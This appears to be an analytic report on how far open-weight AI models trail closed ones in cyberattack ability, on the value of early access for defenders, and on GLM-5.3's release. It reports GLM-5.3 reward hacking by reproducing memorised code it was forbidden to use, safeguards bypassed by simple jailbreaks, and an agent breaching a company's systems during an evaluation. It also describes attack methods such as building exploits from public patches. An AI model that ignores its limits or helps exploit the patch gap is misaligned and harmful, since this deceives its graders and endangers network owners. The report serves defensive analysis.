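There were too few runs to rank the models. Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Both models failed on Zero Energy, but this is weak evidence that they are equally good, since a much weaker model would also have failed. The results do show that a freely available model can now break into a small company network with ordinary protections, at least when nobody is defending it.

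Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot began selling the Chinese model through its service on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. The lag was four and a half months to the hosted version and almost five to the promised date for the weights. If a closed model older than Mythos 5 would have done as well on these ranges, the true lag is longer.

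Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI didn't need to modify it or bypass any safeguards. Each successful attack cost about $42. If that figure leaves out failed runs, and those cost about the same, an attacker would spend roughly $140 per successful attack on Doing Life.

### The closed frontier moves on

By the time Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5, OpenAI had models well ahead of both. AISI built the Zero Energy network without deliberately planting any route for an attacker, and put it through a security design review. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a fault in the testing equipment stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2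 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It also lists three conditions that made the attack easier than a real one: AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. For comparing models, the contrast between Astra's success and the failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is more informative than the success alone.

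General benchmarks did not show this difference. Willison notes that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, scored the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 for overall ability and the closed GPT-6 Astra at 53. Astra is nevertheless far better at attacking a well-protected network.

### Other estimates

Epoch AI also maintains an index based only on cyber benchmarks. As of 16 October, the best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3, trailed the closed frontier by an estimated six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The estimate does not account for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out a week later and which AISI found to be comparable to Mythos 5.

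Lyptus Research instead measured time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method, which uses the time a person needs as a measure of a task's difficulty, tests models on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to their success rates, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Lyptus used 291 tasks and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The open model used for that estimate was GLM-5, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study.

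Lbath and colleagues found longer lags in their November review. Open-weight models were about eight months behind on twelve benchmarks and about 10 to 12 months behind in first documented use on real software. They caught up in finding and confirming vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues found that patching was the least measured skill, so nobody can say with much confidence how far behind open-weight models are in it.

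The lag is shorter in general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, reports an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026.

| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 (GLM-5.2), 5 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | The Last Ones | Almost 7 (GLM-5.2), more than 7 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
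| AISI, December 2026 | Three new ranges | Almost 5, to the release of weights (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 (GLM-5.3) |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Time horizon on 291 cyber tasks | 5.7 (GLM-5) |
| Lbath and colleagues, November 2026 | Twelve benchmarks | About 8 |
| Lbath and colleagues, November 2026 | First documented use on real software | About 10–12 |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |

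### Why the numbers differ

Whether an open-weight model trails a closed one can depend on the benchmark. When CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model, it also published scores for Claude Opus 4, a closed model from May 2025, and gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released three months later. gpt-oss scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on Cybench, which consists of exercises from hacking competitions (49.5 to 46.9), but much lower on CVE-Bench, which uses published vulnerabilities (42.2 to 66.7).

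The tasks developers train for also explain some of the difference between cyber and general lags. A developer can do well on a general index by training mostly on programming and reasoning, and little on cyberattacks. Kimi K3 had strong general scores but weak cyber ones. This may be because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers in other subjects, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests.

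A model may also have seen the answers to a public benchmark in training. Private tests avoid this, but outsiders can't check them. Even when a model hasn't seen the answers, scores near the maximum are uninformative, because an open-weight model can look level with a closed one when neither has room to score higher. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that this ceiling had hidden a difference in exploit writing between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which became clear only on harder benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of that drop may be due to harder vulnerabilities rather than remembered answers, but either way the old version is now of little use for measuring how far open-weight models trail.

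Evaluators also differ in how much effort they put into getting the best performance from a model. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A token limit can also cause underestimates for models that need a lot of text to reach an answer. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, its time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, The Decoder reports. Lyptus estimates that time horizons double every 5.7 months, so the increase was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is longer than most estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models. An attacker with an older open-weight model and plenty of money may therefore do better than you would expect from a benchmark with a low token limit.

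The 10 to 12 month lag that Lbath and colleagues report for real software probably has a different cause. They count a level of ability as reached only when someone has run a system on real code and published the results, and most of those results hold up. Researchers who can use a stronger closed model have little reason to do this with an open-weight one, and criminals don't publish their results. The figure is a good guide to when the public learned that open-weight models could do the work, but the models may have been able to do it earlier.

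Finally, developers finish and test models before releasing them, and they may never release some of their strongest ones. The lag would be longer if open-weight models were compared with closed developers' internal models instead of their released ones, although Moonshot and Z.ai also have their own models for some time before release.

The most useful starting date depends on the purpose. Estimating the risk from attackers requires knowing when the weights become public. Defenders' head start begins when vetted partners first get access, and Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview in April. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, as Anthropic says, Kimi K3.1 Pro ended that head start no later than November, after about seven months.

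### Is the gap narrowing?

The gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models narrowed from 2025 to mid-2026 and has been fairly steady since. The best evidence is from AISI, because it has tracked the gap with its own tests for the longest time. It found that open-weight models trailed by six to ten months for most of 2025 and by four to seven months in July 2026, and in December it concluded that the gap "has broadly held". The two ranges overlap slightly, so the narrowing may be smaller than they suggest.

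The gap in general ability has not narrowed in the same way. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag was three months in October 2025, according to its *Open weights vs closed weights models*, and four months by May 2026. That one-month change is small given how sensitive these calculations are to a point or two of score.

The danger from open-weight models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. Suppose that the best closed model can complete three-hour tasks, that this length doubles every 5.7 months, and that open-weight models are 5.7 months behind. The best open-weight model can then complete tasks of an hour and a half. After another 5.7 months, the closed model reaches six hours and the open-weight one three. The lag hasn't changed, but the tasks that anyone can carry out with a downloaded model have doubled in length. Over a year, they would grow more than fourfold.

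By the same arithmetic, faster progress widens the gap in ability between open-weight and closed models even if the lag in months stays the same. AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.1 to 5.0 months before Mythos Preview, depending on which model it left out. At a doubling time of 4.1 months, a model that is 5.7 months behind can complete tasks only about 38% as long as those the frontier model can complete, compared with half as long in the example above.

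Open-weight models' absolute ability matters more to a network's owner than either comparison. A small company with defences like those of Doing Life became easier to attack in November, when Moonshot published the weights. GPT-6.2 Astra's later success against a much harder target did not change that. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. GPT-6 Astra was available by late October 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model that can defeat Zero Energy would arrive between about February and May 2027.

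That forecast depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. If China's Commerce Ministry adopts the curbs it has discussed with them, the lag could grow suddenly.

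## Does a delay before wide release help defenders?

If a developer releases a model to selected defenders first, those defenders have about four to seven months before anyone can download a model of similar cyber ability, based on the lag that AISI measured. A repair protects people only after they install it, so the value of the delay depends on how many people install repairs in that time.

### The head-start argument

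The case for delay has five steps, and each needs something to be true.

1. Defenders get the strongest model first. The model has to be better than anything attackers already have, and the group has to include the people who look after widely used software.
2. They find flaws with it. These have to be largely the flaws that attackers would later find with a similar model. If a program contains thousands of serious flaws and every search turns up a different few dozen, removing one batch changes little.
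3. Maintainers fix the flaws, which requires enough skilled people to check reports, write patches and test them.
4. Users install the fixes promptly.
5. All of this happens before comparable models spread. Nobody can leak the weights, and no rival can publish an equivalent model too soon.

Anthropic met the first condition in one respect when it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company did so largely because the model could turn flaws into components of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and judged the model a major advance in that skill. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier says the model is no better than others at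 finding vulnerabilities.

Both could be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. A model whose main advantage is in writing exploits is a good candidate for delay, since attackers need exploits and defenders can often manage with just a confirmed flaw. But its early users get less of a head start in finding flaws, because attackers and excluded defenders can search for them with models already on sale.

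### Who had Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations access to the model to examine their own code and open-source software, according to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

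On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. But the open-weight GLM-5.3, released in August, nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test of browser exploits, succeeding in 12% of attempts against 14%, according to figures from Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite. By that measure, the April partners had a head start of less than five months and the June group less than three.

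Defenders outside the programme had no head start. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai raised this objection when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and smaller security teams without a few closed-model companies controlling them. Anthropic partly agrees. It estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had invited about 200.

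A partner's repairs can also protect people who never use the model. If Google fixes a flaw in Chrome, a small hospital gets the fix in its next update. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the June partners could affect more than 100 million people, so a few hundred well-chosen organisations can cover much of the software that people share. Their repairs don't cover software that the hospital wrote itself, or a small supplier's product that no partner examines. The hospital and the supplier can use public models, which Anthropic says already find many vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones.

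### From 10,000 discoveries to 629 open-source fixes

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Most partners had each found hundreds. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them in the two most serious classes. The update gives no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

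The record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned separately and for which it publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the reports and fixes listed on Anthropic's public page as of 22 May. Anthropic (2026) gives the November count, which includes flaws that other Claude models found.

| Open-source software, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
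|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

A fix in this table means the maintainer released a patch. Anthropic notes that many users may not have installed it, and nobody has published how many have.

In May, Anthropic said it had counted few fixes because most reports were still within the usual 90-day period, it was probably missing some unannounced fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By November, the 90-day period had ended for the early reports. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws in more than five months.

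Some reports did not warrant a fix. Outside security firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but Anthropic sent many others to maintainers without outside review. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers issued fixes for 25% of the reports that a firm had reviewed and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's published records about five months after the launch. The summary page counted 421 fixes, while the detailed ledger listed 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The figure of 10,000 serious flaws may therefore also be too high, although the partners' engineers know their own code better than a model scanning an unfamiliar project does. Anthropic withholds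 details of unfixed flaws to protect users, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking its totals.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In another case, the security company AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it, according to VulnCheck. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks and that attackers tried to exploit before the agreed publication date.

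These collisions support the second step of the head-start argument, because they show different searchers finding the same flaws. They also make it dangerous to leave a flaw unrepaired, since an attacker may find it too. In November, Anthropic had almost 33,000 possible vulnerabilities it had not yet reported. Some will be false alarms, but an attacker who finds a real one gains from every week the maintainer doesn't know about it.

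### Firefox in April 2026

A partner that owns the code and employs people to repair it can fix many bugs quickly, as Mozilla did with Firefox. It fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) attributes 271 of the April fixes to Mythos Preview, all in version 150. Outsiders reported 41 of the bugs, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. It found about a third of those 111 with Mythos Preview but fixed them in other versions, a third with other models, and a third by methods such as fuzzing. In total, Mythos Preview found nearly three-quarters of the bugs fixed in April.

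Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. An attacker usually needs to combine several bugs to take over a computer, because Firefox isolates the code that displays web pages from the rest of the machine. Mozilla seldom builds exploits to check which bugs attackers could use.

Mozilla credits the increase from about 65 fixes a month to 423 to both stronger models and improvements to its own harness. It had already built the harness around its existing fuzzing system, and had found many unknown flaws with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6. It could then swap in Mythos Preview with little effort. The increase therefore overstates what early access alone contributed.

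More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla could also remove duplicate reports, test patches and schedule releases within one organisation. Few open-source projects have that many staff, so Firefox is closer to the best case for a head start than to a typical one.

Some of the protection came from Mozilla's earlier work. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's isolation by altering prototypes, the objects from which other objects in the program inherit their behaviour. Mozilla had responded by locking prototypes by default, and it later saw in its logs that Mythos Preview had tried this route many times and failed. A change like this can block attacks that use flaws nobody has found yet, so it is still useful after a head start ends, even if many individual bugs remain.

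### Is repair now the bottleneck?

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, published in May, argue that AI has moved the main constraint on defenders from finding flaws to checking, prioritising and repairing them. Their word "bugonomics" means the economics of that work. They express the cost of one accepted fix as:

cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) ÷ (N × p)

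G is the effort needed to find possible vulnerabilities, V to check them, R to prepare patches and tests, and T for the maintainer to review and release the fixes. N is the number of reports, and p is the share that are real. A better model lowers G and may raise p, but the maintainer still has to review and release a fix for each real flaw (T).

Their example comes from an earlier search of Firefox with Opus 4.6. Anthropic submitted 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, so someone had to examine about five reports for each one accepted. If each check took between half an hour and two hours at $100 to $250 an hour, checking cost between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. In a separate search with Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs and found several dozen flaws. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which puts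 the model's cost at no more than about $417 to $833 per finding. The hours and wages are assumptions, but the comparison shows that checking can easily cost more than running the model.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its own programme, saying in May that verification, disclosure and patching now limited progress. Its spending favoured discovery, with up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits were for its own product, so the two amounts are not equivalent costs to Anthropic. Even so, if Pesoli and colleagues are right, an extra dollar would probably have protected more people if spent on maintainers rather than scanning.

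They argue that whoever runs the search should also pay to check the results and prepare patches before contacting a project. Otherwise, volunteers do that work unpaid. They propose measuring success by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. They also criticise fully closed access, because outsiders can't tell whether a restricted model reduces the total work or just moves it to maintainers.

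Companies have much less trouble repairing flaws in their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product to business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The product used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. These flaws may differ in severity from those Mythos Preview found, but the comparison suggests that control over the code can matter more than access to the strongest model.

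Lbath and colleagues found the same difference across disclosure programmes. Outside maintainers fixed between 5% and 26% of reports that arrived in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% when finders sent a smaller, selected set. The fix rate for bulk reports was already low before language models. The programmes also differ in what they examine and how serious the flaws are, so better selection may not explain the whole gap.

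### A six-month timetable

Suppose defenders get a model on 1 January, and attackers can download an equivalent on 1 July. Defenders take two months to find a flaw and three to fix it. They release the patch at the start of June, leaving 30 days for people to install it.

*Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019), a study of updates at 28,000 organisations between 2015 and 2017, gives an idea of how far patch installation would get during a delay. For twelve programs that staff used on their computers, a patch took 67 days on average to reach half of the vulnerable machines and 200 days to reach 90%. These averages leave out machines that never got the patch.

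In a rough model, half of the machines still unpatched install the patch every 67 days, so the share protected after *t* days is 1 − 2^(−*t*/67). This gives 87% after 200 days, close to the measured 90%. After a 30-day delay it gives 27%, so nearly three-quarters of the machines would still be vulnerable when attackers got the new AI model.

| Change to the example | Days left for installation | Machines protected on the closing date |
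|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 27% |
| Defenders find the flaw in one month | 60 | 46% |
| Maintainers fix it in one month | 90 | 61% |
| Users install patches twice as fast | 30 | 46% |
| The window lasts nine months | 120 | 71% |
| The window lasts four months | None | 0% |

Saving a month in finding or fixing flaws has the same effect as adding a month to the window, because either gives users another month to install the patch. Faster repair could save the most time in this example because repair is the longest step before release. Users also can't install a patch until maintainers have written one. If maintainers fixed a quarter of the flaws in time, and 27% of machines had each patch, defenders would have removed only about 7% of the original exposure.

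The time it takes to install patches limits how much a delay can help defenders. Even if defenders found and fixed the flaw on the first day, a patch that takes 200 days to reach 90% of machines would not reach that many within six months. Servers took longer, at 282 days on average.

Update times vary widely around the averages. Chrome updates reached 90% of company machines in 78 days, while Firefox updates took 161. At Firefox's old pace, the April 2026 fixes would have reached 90% between mid-September and early October, after the release of GLM-5.3. Automatic updates may work faster now, but organisations were already struggling with urgent patches in 2025. CyberScoop reports Verizon's finding that they fully repaired 26% of the flaws on a US government list of known exploited vulnerabilities that year, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to complete a repair rose from 32 to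 43 days. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that these figures predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery.

Z.ai tried a much shorter delay in August, withholding GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted this time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Two weeks is very little time for patching. Under the assumptions above, a patch available on the first day would reach about 13% of machines by the end of the two weeks.

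### When a fix reveals the flaw

The timetable leaves out the time attackers need to find the flaw once they have the model. A delay would be considerably more useful if attackers also took two months, because users would then have 90 days to install the patch and 61% of machines would be safe.

But attackers can often find a flaw by comparing the old code with the patched version, without having to search for it from scratch. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours, and an open-weight model has since done similar work on Firefox. Each fix therefore protects people who install it but helps attackers target those who haven't. In introducing its research on such attacks, Anthropic attributes a large part of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

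Leaving the flaw unpatched would be worse if others are likely to find it. Defenders can reduce the danger by making patches less informative and installing them faster. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update late, though it published a small sample early in this case. The changed code is still visible while the reports are private. Silent updates protect users better. In a study cited by Lbath and colleagues, they reached half of vulnerable computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

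Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an earlier open-weight model could already help criminals run teams of hacking agents on private machines. Delaying a stronger model would not stop those attacks, but it could still keep attackers from exploiting harder flaws that require the stronger model.

### What changed in the public records of 2026

Lbath and colleagues tested several predictions about AI and security against public records. They found that organisations published 89,749 records of disclosed vulnerabilities (CVEs) between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated high or critical grew from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Among software whose bugs the researchers could date, serious flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

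AI probably contributed to the increase, but the records can't show by how much because most don't list any tool. Each quarter, only 2.4% to 2.8% of them list an AI system as the finder.

Records of flaws that companies reported in their own products grew fastest, rising 2.8-fold, while records from third parties rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues infer that owners of code have gained most from AI discovery, which supports giving owners early access. But the number of people and groups credited with discoveries rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and newcomers received 70% of the credits, so discovery was spreading well beyond a few restricted programmes, whichever tools the newcomers used.

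Software makers did not become noticeably faster at fixing vulnerabilities between 2016 and 2026. In a sample of 1,417 disclosures handled by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes vulnerability reports to software makers, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year. This is close to the three months in the timetable and would take up most of a four-month window. Chrome was faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports in 2026 and 16 to 26 days for those that named an AI system.

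The median held steady while the number of discoveries more than doubled, which suggests that many software makers kept up. But the median covers only flaws that they fixed, so a growing backlog of unanswered reports would not change it. The low repair rates for bulk reports suggest that such a backlog exists.

The time from disclosure to attack has not noticeably shortened. Among flaws added to the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication, Lbath and colleagues found a median delay of two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The security company Mandiant, using a different measure, estimates that the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. By 2025 its estimate was minus seven days, meaning attacks typically began before the patch. Most of that fall came before AI systems were finding flaws in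 real software.

Supporters of delay can point out that attacks did not measurably accelerate while the strongest models were restricted, despite the surge in discoveries. Opponents can reply that attackers may not have been using AI on a large scale, so the restriction would have had little to prevent. Lbath and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. They conclude that restricting frontier models gains only months, and that defenders should assume attackers have similar abilities.

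Their attack figures for 2026 cover vulnerabilities published up to mid-July, before GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, so they describe the period of the head start. If the limited release was holding attacks back, the rise after it ended would appear only in records from September onwards.

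## What did the open release of GLM-5.3 change for attackers and defenders?

At the end of August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which had nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview on one test of browser exploits. Anyone with enough hardware could now run such a model privately.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell the model with almost no conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploits. Axios reports that Z.ai restricted access only during the two-week preview for security partners, and acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after that.

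### What Z.ai announced

Outsiders already had a fair idea of how capable GLM-5.3 would be. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the previous model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability and called its safeguards and security "mixed". GLM-5.3 uses the same base model. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai attributes the whole improvement to further training, including more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. Some of GLM-5.3's tasks involved finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments.

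By Z.ai's own test scores, published with the announcement on 14 August, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Claude Mythos 5 in finding flaws but not in exploiting them. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives it a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, where the model has to develop an exploit, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's score but well below that of Mythos 5.

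GLM-5.3 does seem to have double GLM-5.2's ability to develop exploits. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the model in October and also found that this ability had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2 and did not need a new base model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could continue the same kind of training. In ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe predicts that governments will do this to turn models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons. Tests of the released model may therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could eventually do with it.

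### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's own tests followed on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that in this comparison GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference of six, so the two models were about equal on this test. GLM-5.3's lower score on ExploitBench suggests that they might not be equal on other tests.

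Fasano and colleagues also found that, in simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would gain customers if companies came to see open-weight models as dangerous. The blogger jyn points out this financial motive in *a year to fix security* but thinks Anthropic is right in this case. The security company Irregular and the research group Epoch AI had no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 for offensive work.

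Closed models can have weak safeguards too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the research organisation Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers can repair the safeguards for every user at once, which Z.ai can't do for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3.

Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, complete steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better, but GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's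 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Counting a single success is generous because it treats a scenario the model completes by luck the same as one it completes every time, but it may be the right standard for an attacker who can easily try again.

Irregular's other tests give a reason to distrust some scores for finding vulnerabilities. The company inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original program can spot the change by comparing the two versions. Sometimes memory gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made, so the 80% does not mean that four-fifths of the successes were false.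 Closed models also reconstruct code from memory. A company's private code is unlikely to be in the training data, so a model may find fewer flaws there than its scores on public code suggest.

Those tests did not forbid the model from using its memory. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited it from reproducing memorised code, but it repeatedly did so, word for word, to reach correct answers. Irregular classed this as reward hacking, meaning that the model got the expected result by getting round a restriction that the test depended on. A grader who checked only the answers would have missed it. This matters to a security team that wants to let the model work on live systems, where an agent that ignores a limit can do damage even if it completes its task.

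### Firefox and the patch gap

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use fixes in Firefox's public code to attack the version people were still running. The test covered six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out.

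GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six. Each attack produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version.

That price excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with few resources, but their work on Firefox cost more than $100,000 in total, including early trials and building a realistic offline test environment. An attacker would have to pay for at least some of this. If an attacker spent as much on preparation and then targeted every weekly release for a year, the average cost would be about $3,000 per version. A casual hacker probably wouldn't spend that much, but an established criminal group could.

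The model needed both a public fix and a separate, unpublished flaw to attack the most recent versions of Firefox successfully. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. That should make later attacks of the same kind harder. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on computing. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because an attempt with better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed.

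Mythos Preview could already write browser exploits from public patches, but Anthropic controlled who used it. Before GLM-5.3, an attacker needed either access to a model like that or a lot of time and expertise. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the open release gave more people a dangerous ability.

There was also a weakness in how Z.ai ran its own service. The researchers paid to use GLM-5.3 through hosted services, and no provider blocked them, including Z.ai. They had described the work as a security exercise, but say that their activity was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack. Z.ai could have monitored this use even after publishing the weights. Blocking it would have made an attack harder, though an attacker could still have found another provider or downloaded the model.

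Software makers have more control over the patch gap than over who has the model. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. A fix that becomes public just after one update may wait nearly seven days for the next. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit then has about five days to use it before any user can install the fix, and an attacker who needs 12 hours has about six and a half. Updating weekly instead of monthly helps a great deal, but the model is fast enough for an attacker to build an exploit before the next update.

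Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and move them from test versions to the main release more quickly. They also advise against publishing fixes for several flaws at once if an attacker could combine those flaws. When an open-source project keeps fixes private, fewer people can check them for mistakes. Closed-source software has some protection because attackers can't read its code directly, but that protection is weakening. Anthropic has shown that a Mythos model can work out fixes from the finished Windows program. Epoch AI has not tested whether an open-weight model can do the same.

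### What defenders gained

In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems that OpenAI's agents had carried out during an evaluation. Axios reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2 because the guardrails on American models had stopped them from helping.

SaferAI, a non-profit, had the same problem when it tested GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, while Opus refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test. This shows that Claude's safeguards were much stronger, but also that a security team rehearsing an attack on its own network may find a closed model useless without trusted access. Developers can solve much of this problem by vetting users in advance, but a company that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to apply.

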